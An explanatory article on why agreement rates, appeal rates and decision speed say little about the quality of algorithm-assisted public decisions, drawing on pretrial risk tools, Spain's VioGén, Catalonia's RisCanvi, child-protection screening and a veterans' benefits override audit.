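# Judging AI-assisted public decisions: what appeals, speed and agreement rates leave out

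## How tool-assisted public decisions are made and counted

Courts, police forces, prisons, child-protection offices and benefits agencies use algorithms to help decide individual cases. These tools range from points-based scoring systems to large language models. The tool produces a score, summary or recommendation, and an official, such as a judge, police officer, caseworker or claims processor, then makes the final decision. Many of the tools are risk assessments, which estimate how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date or being assaulted again.

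Agencies often judge these tools by three figures. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that people challenge. The third figure is how long a decision takes. All three are adoption metrics, meaning they show whether officials use a tool and whether people accept the results. The Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia, the federal agency that supervises people awaiting trial there, publishes an agreement rate. Its *PSA Performance Outcomes* (2026) reports that judges' initial release orders matched the agency's recommendations in 83% of cases in fiscal year 2025, against a target of 68–72%.

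An agency may report high agreement, few appeals and quicker decisions. To judge from these figures whether its decisions are good, readers need to know what each one counts and when in a case it is recorded.

### One case from arrest to review

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides at a first hearing how a person under arrest will await trial. The commissioner can order a signature bond, which lets the person go home without paying anything, or a cash bond, which keeps the person in jail until someone pays it. In 2017 the county began giving commissioners the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment that dozens of American jurisdictions had adopted by 2020. It is distinct from the Washington agency with the same initials. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) described the routine in detail in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation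 of the PSA-DMF System*.

Each morning the county's assessors received a list of arrestees from the jail. They looked up each person in Wisconsin's court records, the FBI's national crime database and public records from other places, then entered the results into a computer program that calculated the scores and the recommendation. The assessors printed the result for the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender, and the two lawyers ordinarily saw it only minutes before the hearings began. A hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner went over the charges, the police affidavit and the printout, listened to both lawyers and announced a decision, and the arrestee received a written order. Anyone who stayed in jail could then, in principle, ask a judge to review the bail every 72 hours, but in practice a case had one review, or two or three at most. Few of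 the judges consulted the printout.

*Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (WisContext, 2019) describes one such hearing, held in May 2018 for a 27-year-old man. He had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. His risk scores, out of 6, were 4 for failing to appear in court and 3 for a new arrest, with no warning flag for violence. The recommendation was a signature bond without conditions. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

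Each adoption metric comes from a different point in this sequence. The scoring program stores the recommendation and the court's case system stores the order, so the agreement rate can be calculated by joining the two records. Speed comes from timestamps, and here it is the number of hours between booking at the jail and the first hearing. The appeal rate comes from the court file, once a person asks for a review. The overturn rate comes last and is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. It is the only one of these metrics that involves a second look at a decision, and it covers only appealed cases.

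Timestamps are also easy to misread. A court rule change that took effect in Dane County ten months before the tool was introduced cut the median wait for a first hearing from 64.5 to 47.7 hours. Someone carelessly comparing the years before and after the tool's introduction could attribute the shorter wait to the tool.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Researchers developed the assessment with money from Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, and finished in 2013. They wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States and need no interview with the arrested person. It leaves out race and gender and uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates,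 and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

The tool uses different combinations of these factors to produce scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent arrest. The results can be worked out by hand from the points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports the tool's users. For failure to appear, a pending charge adds one point, any earlier conviction adds one, a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two (two or more add four), and an older missed hearing adds one. A total of three or four points converts to a score of 4.

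The scores of the man in the Wisconsin case match these tables if he had no earlier convictions and had missed his hearing within the past two years. For failure to appear, the pending charge and the missed hearing give 1 + 2 = 3 points, which converts to a score of 4. For a new arrest, they give 3 + 1 = 4 points, which converts to a score of 3. The violence flag requires at least four points on a third table, where he would have had one, or three if his current charge counted as violent.

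In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and to have been rounded to whole numbers. Most risk assessments in use around the world seem to be of this older type, which looks nothing like the popular picture of artificial intelligence.

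A second step turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe Dane County's version of this step as a "deterministic formula", meaning that the same inputs always give the same recommendation. Local officials write the formula, usually as a grid. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the two scores place a person at one of five risk levels, and the violence flag moves the person up one level. The first four levels lead to release, with supervision that increases from none to intensive, and the fifth leads to a detention hearing. The current advice, in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, is to leave detention out of the grid, on the ground that the law decides who is eligible for it.

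Two people with identical scores may therefore get different recommendations in different cities, and agreement rates are not directly comparable between cities. The grid can also leave out the seriousness of the charge. According to the same guide, a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many places add special guidance for such charges. Elsewhere, the judge has to notice that the score doesn't reflect the charge.

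A judge may make a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, which is called an override. The word has a second meaning among the tool's users, which can cause confusion. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* forbids "overrides" in the sense of local policies that alter the scores, but judges remain free to disagree with the recommendation.

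### What counts as a correct decision

Risk decisions depend on a prediction, and a later event, such as whether a released person returns to court, partly shows who was right. This evidence is often less clear than it seems. The man in the Wisconsin case appeared in court two months after his release, with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a morning hearing that he believed was in the afternoon. He arrived later that day, and the court cancelled the warrant it had planned. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so his missed hearing may not count as one.

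New arrests are an even weaker measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime varies with police resources. An arrest also does not prove that the person committed an offence. For people who stay in jail, no outcome can be observed. This is known as the selective labels problem.

When a claims processor makes an entitlement decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit, the standard is the law applied to the facts. Nothing the claimant does afterwards will settle whether the decision was correct. To check the decision, somebody has to go back to the file, establish the facts and apply the rules again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment as their subject partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure than a missed court date.

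The two can overlap. Bail is a risk decision, but Wisconsin law also limits the amount to what is necessary to make sure the defendant appears, so a commissioner could predict the risk correctly and still break that rule by setting bail too high.

Accuracy is the share of decisions or predictions that are correct, and it can be badly misleading on its own. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate even though it is useless. It is better to count the two kinds of error separately. A false positive is a prediction that a person will miss court or commit a crime when they would not, or a decision that assumes they will, such as setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. A false negative is the reverse, such as releasing a person who then misses court or commits a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi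 observe that lowering the threshold for "high risk" catches more true cases but also produces more false positives. Where to set the threshold is a question of values, which data cannot answer.

A tool adds another layer, because the recommendation and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Where there are only two options, four combinations are possible:

| | Decision-maker follows the recommendation | Decision-maker overrides it |
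|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Corrected error |

Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the recommendation is accepted, so it includes both correct decisions and over-reliance.

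Deference means following a recommendation because the tool gave it, without judging the case independently. Agreement counts don't separate a judge who defers from one who thinks the case through and reaches the same answer as the tool. The commissioner who heard most of Dane County's cases told Greiner and colleagues that he studied the failure-to-appear score and the missed hearings behind it. He gave less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. His cases still counted as agreement whenever his order matched the recommendation.

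### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on risk assessment by three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions with it. Answering one question does not answer the next, because a tool may predict reasonably well but no better than judges, or predict better than judges but fail to improve their decisions, perhaps because they ignore it.

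On the first question, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person for whom the predicted event happened had a higher score than a randomly chosen person for whom it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found values from 0.57 to 0.75. The better tools in these ranges therefore rank such a pair correctly about seven times in ten, which is useful but leaves many mistakes. The AUC also does not measure calibration, which few studies report. In a well-calibrated tool, the event happens to about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10%.

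The evidence on the second question is mixed. Judges can consider things that no database holds, such as signs of remorse, but fatigue and a defendant's demeanour may also sway them. On the third question, the effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most. The first randomised field trial, in Dane County, found no significant change in error rates.

Adoption metrics answer none of these questions. Judges who followed a worthless tool in every case would produce an agreement rate of 100%.

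### Why agencies count adoption

These figures are attractive mainly because they take little extra work to collect. *PSA Requirements* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, prohibits staff from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error, so wherever the tool is in use a computer has already produced the scores. Courts record their orders anyway. The same initiative's *Guide to Pretrial Performance Measures* encourages agencies to automate their reports, because collecting data manually takes a lot of time and invites mistakes.

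That guide lists agreement with the recommended conditions as a process measure, which describes what an agency did. Outcome measures, such as the court appearance rate, describe what the agency achieved. The Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia says it introduced its agreement rate to gauge "how often judges concur" with its recommendations, but it lists the rate among four "key outcome measures", alongside appearance and arrest-free rates. That label makes the agreement rate look like a measure of success.

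Such counts can be available quickly but contain little information, as in Dane County. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *Quarterly Report to the Pretrial Subcommittee* (2020) appeared in draft in March 2020 and covered cases through December 2019. Among 6,806 cases with a commissioner's decision, the tool recommended a signature bond in 58% and commissioners ordered one in 73%. The order must therefore have differed from the recommendation in at least one case in seven. The true figure could be much higher, because a harsher order in one case and a more lenient one in another cancel out in the totals. Not all of these differences were overrides, because the trial was under way and commissioners decided many cases without seeing the tool's printout.

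Finding out whether the printout helped took far longer. Greiner and colleagues had to randomise cases for thirty months and plan to follow each person for two years. When they published their interim report in August 2020, three years after the trial began, they had roughly a fifth of the information they expected to collect.

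## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Suppose a tool recommends one of two options, such as release or detention, and is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. Four decision-makers each review all 1,000 cases. Three override 100 recommendations each, and the fourth accepts them all.

| Which recommendations the decision-maker overrides | Errors overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Agreement rate | Final accuracy |
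|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 100 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| A random selection | about 15 | about 85 | 90% | about 78% |
| Only right ones | 0 | 100 | 90% | 75% |
| None (a rubber stamp) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 85% |

In the random case, 15% of the recommendations are wrong, so 100 overrides correct about 15 errors and reverse about 85 correct recommendations. That leaves about 850 + 15 − 85 = 780 correct decisions. The best and worst decision-makers in the table have the same agreement rate, and the one with the highest rate did no checking.

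The general formula, with every term a share of all cases, is:

Final accuracy = tool accuracy + errors overridden − correct recommendations overridden

The agreement rate is 100% minus the percentage of cases in which officials override the AI, whether the override corrects a mistake or introduces one. Accuracy depends on how many more overrides correct mistakes than introduce them, which can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone.

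Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors. This is hard when the tool is usually right, because the decision-maker has to pick out the unusual cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right. Final accuracy can also never differ from the tool's accuracy by more than the override rate. If officials follow a tool in 98% of cases, their decisions are at most two percentage points more or less accurate than its recommendations. A very high agreement rate therefore shows that the decisions are about as accurate as the tool.

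When a decision has more than two options, an official can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong answer, so only overrides that reach the right answer count as corrections.

### Agreement without influence

A high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that officials defer to a tool, though people often read it that way. A person and a tool can agree often without either affecting the other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges and risk assessments draw on much of the same information, such as age, charges and criminal record. Some matches also happen by chance. If a tool recommends release in 80% of cases and a judge releases 80% of people at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

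Influence is how much more often decisions match the recommendation when officials can see it than when they can't. Measuring it requires some decisions made with the recommendation hidden. In Dane County, decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the commissioner had the printout, but showing it had raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in just 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

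More influence from a tool improves decisions if its advice is better than the official's own judgment, and worsens them if the advice is worse. A tool with almost no influence can't be improving decisions much, even if the agreement rate is high.

### Spain's VioGén and the 95% figure

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The tool adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines her protection, from mainly follow-up calls at the lowest levels to round-the-clock police protection at the highest. Until 2025 it used five levels: "unappreciated" (often translated as negligible), low, medium, high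 and extreme.

Accounts of VioGén often report that officers keep the tool's risk level in about 95% of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, took this figure from a 2014 study. The ministry had not given Eticas access to its data. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also traces the figure to a 2014 study. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, gives an override rate of about 5% and cites Eticas. Officials also gave the 95% figure to the *New York Times* for a 2024 report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished. The officials may have had newer data, but the other accounts all rely on research from 2014, and the ministry has revised the questionnaire since then.

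Even if the figure is still right, VioGén's rules make it hard to interpret. Officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, so a case counts as agreement even if the officer thinks the level is too high. Raising a level also creates more work, which may deter officers who are already stretched. A police union told the *New York Times* that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Because officers fill in the form themselves, one who senses danger may also answer "yes" when unsure and get a higher level without an override. All these cases count as agreement, even though the officer may not trust the tool at all.

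Eticas concluded that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. That may be true, but the 95% agreement rate can't establish it without a comparison with officers who assessed cases before seeing the tool's result. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC there are no systematic studies of how VioGén influences police or courts.

A risk rating sometimes influences the judge's decision. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. An agreement rate would count the judge's decision as independent confirmation of the rating, even though the judge had partly relied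 on it. Other judges may give the rating less weight. One in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low ratings, and sometimes finds no danger where the rating is medium or high.

### What deaths among women rated low-risk show

According to interior ministry figures in *The Star*, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, have reported being harmed again. Between 2007 and the 2024 report, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. The ministry would not disclose the ratings of the 247, but the *New York Times* found ratings for 98 women in judicial reports, 55 of which were negligible or low.

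VioGén had given low ratings to 55 of the 98 women who died. That 56% is a share of deaths, not the share of all cases that VioGén gets wrong. Calculating an error rate for the low ratings would require a count of all the women who received them, nearly all of whom survived.

A better comparison is with all active cases, about 83% of which were at the lowest two levels. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of homicide, about 83% of the deaths should have been at those levels too, instead of 56%. Deaths per case were nearly four times as high among women rated medium or above as among those rated lower. This estimate is rough because the 83% is from 2024 and the judicial reports are from 2010 to 2022. Protection may also have prevented some deaths among women with higher ratings. The ratings seem to separate higher from lower risk, but most of the women in the judicial reports were in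 the group that gets the least protection.

The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. VioGén's main score also predicts repeat violence of any kind, and the system had no separate scale for homicide until 2019.

Eticas tried to get closer to an error rate by examining the cases of 126 women whose partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. The auditors counted the 71 women who had no protection order as false negatives. But courts grant protection orders, so this measures the whole system rather than the tool, as Eticas acknowledges. Lobna Hemid's case, near Madrid, shows the difference. In January 2022 VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. A few days later she obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. He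 killed her seven weeks after the assessment. Because she had an order, her case would count under Eticas's definitions as "insufficient protection" and not as a false negative, despite the low rating.

A ministry researcher dismissed the audit because Eticas had not used VioGén's own data. But the ministry had not taken up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit from the inside.

Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. According to Eticas, VioGén's designers chose the cut-offs between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A woman's level therefore reflects both an estimate of the danger she faces and a decision about how many women the police can protect.

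The agreement rate is little help with such rare events. If officers raise the risk level in 5% of cases, that is about 500 women in every 10,000. Partners later kill about three in every 10,000. The agreement rate would be the same whether the 500 included all three of those women or none of them.

### What has changed since 2025

Spain introduced a new version of the system, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from the Ministry of Territorial Policy. New rules for police took effect in mid-2025. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) removes the "unappreciated" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. It explains that the old label did not fit some cases in which women were later assaulted, sometimes seriously. Officers can still raise the level but not lower it.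 The tool doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as police use it.

Removing a level affects the agreement rate. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at the unappreciated level, 42% were low, 12% were medium and fewer than 1% were higher. If two people assigned levels at random in these proportions, they would agree in 39% of cases. Combining the two lowest levels would increase that to 77%, even though nobody's judgment had improved. Under the new rules, an officer who would once have raised a case from unappreciated to low has nothing to override. Agreement rates from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

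In December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new police risk assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, as reported in RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The next government will be responsible for putting it into effect, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The system is also growing, with a total of 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, 2026).

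### Prisons and job centres

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk assessment called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates, among other things, how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and staff use it when they consider temporary leave and parole. About 100 staff, known as validators, confirm or change the risk level. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official estimates that the validators' level matches the tool's in "95% of cases, if not more".

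RisCanvi shows how poorly such a figure measures quality. An official report from 2014 found that the tool had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. A researcher who examined the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures are consistent if about 11% of inmates reoffended. Among 1,000 inmates, the tool would have correctly flagged about 85 of the 110 who reoffended and wrongly flagged about 383 of the 890 who didn't. About 59% of its ratings would have been right. If validators had agreed with 95% of the ratings, their changes could have raised that share to 64% at best or lowered it to 54% at worst.

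This is an illustration, since the official was speaking several years later and the tool had changed. A 2024 audit by the company Dribia Data Research, which Martínez Cristóbal summarises, found that RisCanvi now produced relatively few false alarms but missed many dangerous inmates. Even its full version missed 72% of those who went on to reoffend violently. A 95% agreement rate is compatible with both this pattern of error and the earlier one.

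The most extreme figure comes from Poland, where job centres used a tool between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases. If that is right, their changes could have raised or lowered the accuracy of the sorting by at most 0.58 percentage points, so checking the clerks' decisions would have been almost the same as checking the tool.

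American judges behave very differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite two studies besides the Dane County trial, including one of sentencing in Virginia, in which judges often overrode the recommendations.

### The case for agreement targets

There is a reasonable argument for encouraging officials to agree with a tool. If fewer than half of their overrides correct errors, cutting overrides at random will improve accuracy. A limit on overrides may do better still if it makes officials save them for the clearest cases. It can also make treatment more consistent, so that a person's liberty depends less on who is on duty. In the Virginia study, race was one predictor of departures from the tool's advice, and these departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

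Agreement rates are also useful for spotting problems. A very low rate may mean that staff are ignoring the tool. A sudden fall in one office may be due to a data fault, poor training or a change in the cases it receives.

Juvenile detention in the United States is the best-known example of a limit on overrides. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, which works to reduce unnecessary detention, encourages local agencies to limit overrides of their screening tools, usually to around 15–20%. A major concern is that staff will detain young people whose scores point to release, which would defeat the purpose of the screening.

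Whether such a ceiling makes sense depends on the tool's accuracy, so an agency needs to know that before it sets a limit. Under a 15% ceiling, officials could correct every error of a tool that is right 85% of the time. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, at least 15% of decisions will be wrong even if every override corrects an error. The agency should also count overrides towards detention separately from overrides towards release, because their consequences are very different.

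Agreement targets can also lead staff to accept recommendations they believe are wrong. An agency can raise its agreement rate by recommending what judges already tend to do. When the Pretrial Services Agency in Washington beat its agreement target, the rate alone couldn't show whether its recommendations had improved, judges had become more deferential, or the recommendations had moved closer to the judges' existing habits.

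### Do judges, police and clerks defer?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. They cite the frequent overrides and the Dane County trial. They also note that the tool's effect on sentencing in Virginia weakened over time, whereas growing dependence would have strengthened it.

The frequent overrides are the weakest part of this argument, because people can reject many right recommendations and still accept many wrong ones. In the opening example, the decision-maker who overrides at random rejects 100 recommendations but still accepts about 135 of the tool's 150 errors.

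The trial is stronger evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations, taken alone, produced more false positives than judges deciding without them. If judges had deferred heavily, their false positives should have risen when they saw the recommendations, but the trial found no significant rise. However, the trial tested one tool in one county, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the good studies come overwhelmingly from the United States.

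It is doubtful whether the conclusion extends to police officers and clerks. A judge at a bail hearing listens to a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who may both give reasons to depart from the recommendation. An officer using VioGén usually has nobody present to challenge the result. Judges are also more independent than officers and clerks. Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials who override a tool expect to take the blame if something goes wrong, whereas those who follow it can blame the procedure. This is plausible, but his evidence for how often police defer is the same 5% override rate, and officers could be following the tool because they fear blame or because they agree with it. Time pressure isn't clearly a difference between the groups, since the hearings in Dane County lasted only a few minutes.

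Changes in the agreement rate over time may reveal more than the rate itself. Eticas cites a 2020 study which observed that Spanish officers became more inclined to rely on VioGén's results when the pandemic increased their workload. If the tool and the cases stayed much the same, the most likely explanation is that busy officers were checking less. But the pandemic may also have changed which women came forward and what they could tell the police, so this evidence is only suggestive.

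## Whether overrides correct errors or add them

In the 1,000-case example, three decision-makers each overrode 100 recommendations, but their accuracy ranged from 75% to 95%. Telling such decision-makers apart requires evidence of how their overrides turned out. For bail decisions, that evidence is incomplete because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. It uses records of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool, which, like the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for defendants with the top new-arrest score and release, with or without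 regular check-ins, for everyone else.

The judges generally decided from the tool's report before the hearing began. Most hearings lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended, unlike in Dane County. Judges released 83% of people and overrode 18% of recommendations. They released 54% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

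### Why following up released people is not enough

An agency could start by checking what happened to the people judges released against the tool's advice. In this city, 29% of these 3,142 people missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released on the tool's advice. The higher rate makes the overrides look bad, but 71% of them led to neither outcome, so most also look right.

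Both readings depend on where the tool's designers set the threshold for detention. Many people with the highest score will cause no trouble if released. A judge who prefers a higher threshold will release more of them, which doesn't make her worse at judging risk. The follow-up also leaves out the other 3,784 overrides, in which judges detained people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

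### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 900 out of 1,000 people, for example, they would compare the misconduct rate among those 900 with the rate among the 900 people from the same 1,000 with the lowest scores from the tool. Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again.

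If the judge is more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks people in the same order, the two groups are identical and the difference is zero. If she ranks people differently, then for each person she releases whom the tool would have held, she holds someone the tool would have released. The people she releases will have a lower misconduct rate than those the tool would have released only if the people she holds are riskier, on average, than those she releases in their place.

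The judge detained some of the tool's 900, so their outcomes are missing. To estimate them, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random within a shift. The judges therefore saw similar people but released different shares of them. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a given score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate a judge might choose.

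### Most judges did worse than the tool

Misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the judges had released the same share of people using the tool's ranking. Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 people who came before the court, so the difference is roughly 20 more people who missed court or were arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

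Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random. Releasing people by lottery would give the same misconduct rate as in the whole population, an estimated 14.7%. The rate among people whom judges actually released was 15.9%. Judges seem to have done particularly poorly when they detained people recommended for release. Estimated misconduct among everyone with that recommendation was 13.8%, about the same as among those in the group whom judges did release, so the people they detained were probably no riskier than the rest.

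The comparison with the tool is much more robust than the comparison with chance. When the researchers varied their method, their definition of misconduct and the group of defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the tool stayed between about 74% and 98%. The share doing worse than chance ranged from 20%, when only missed court dates counted, to 92%, when they extended the line differently. It was 41% without the adjustment for shifts. We can safely say that most of these judges ranked people less well than the tool, but not that most did worse than chance.

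Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The published abstract repeats the 90% and 10% figures. The 2.4-point and 70% figures come from the 2023 working paper.

Every judge had seen the tool's advice, so the result compares judges using the tool with the tool alone. It can't show whether judges would have done worse without the tool. The study also counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay their bail, so the result partly measures how well judges guess what a defendant can afford.

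### Good and bad judges overrode equally often

The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found no significant difference in how often they overrode the tool. Both groups overrode it at similar points on the risk scale and for people with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict a judge's group. Only a past career in the police did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

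The groups differed in how they used information that the tool leaves out. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of risk. They also set cash bail more often, while stronger judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment and supervision.

Weaker judges also seem to have overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. Stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. With so few judges, the difference between the groups could still be partly due to chance.

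A cap on overrides would therefore restrain judges whose overrides help as well as those whose overrides do harm. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict results in the second half. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to grade individual judges. An agency with a few hundred cases per official will have the same problem.

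### When child-protection workers saw the wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Call workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

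For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to the workers' decisions except at the top of the scale.

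The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the workers had listened to the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They also warn that newer staff, who have always worked with a score, might not do as well.

This evidence is about data errors. The benchmark was the score the tool should have displayed, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction of what will happen to a child. Most displayed scores were also close to the correct ones, so many families in the mislabelled cases may have been just under the threshold and worth investigating anyway. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that wrong scores misled workers in more than half of those cases.

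The two studies are compatible. The call workers had a good independent source of information, which showed them the facts the tool had got wrong. The judges worked mainly from the tool's own report and had to predict better than a score that was working properly. Only a few did, apparently by making good use of facts the tool ignored.

### An audit of overrides in veterans' benefits

If a reviewer can establish the right answer from the file, an agency can check overrides without a computer fault or a rota of judges. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs did this for disability claims. Claims processors at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) use a rules-based system that suggests ratings and dates and warns them about possible mistakes. They can override a warning or change a suggested result, and the system prompts them to justify doing so.

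VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) took a random sample of overrides from April to September 2024, checked 244 of them against the law and the claim file, and projected the results to an estimated 50,800 overrides.

| Type of override | Estimated number | Sampled | Override not warranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a repeat medical examination despite a warning | 660 | 137 | 73% | 2% |
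| Rating two conditions despite a warning that the symptoms overlap | 25,900 | 61 | 18% | 18% |
| Extra benefit for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Changing the suggested disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Changing the suggested start date | 160 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The auditors sampled a large share of the rare examination overrides so that they could draw reliable conclusions about them. As a result, the raw sample was misleading. In the first two types, 116 of the 198 sampled overrides (59%) had a problem, but the figure fell to 37% after the auditors weighted each type by its true size. An agency that samples this way has to apply the same weighting before it reports a total.

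That 37%, or about 9,900 overrides, includes two problems. In about 5,200 cases, the processor should not have overridden the system. In one case, a veteran was due a 100% disability rating for six months and 10% after that. The processor overrode a warning, kept the rating at 100% and ordered another examination. The mistake cost about $16,000 in overpaid benefits and $490 for the examination.

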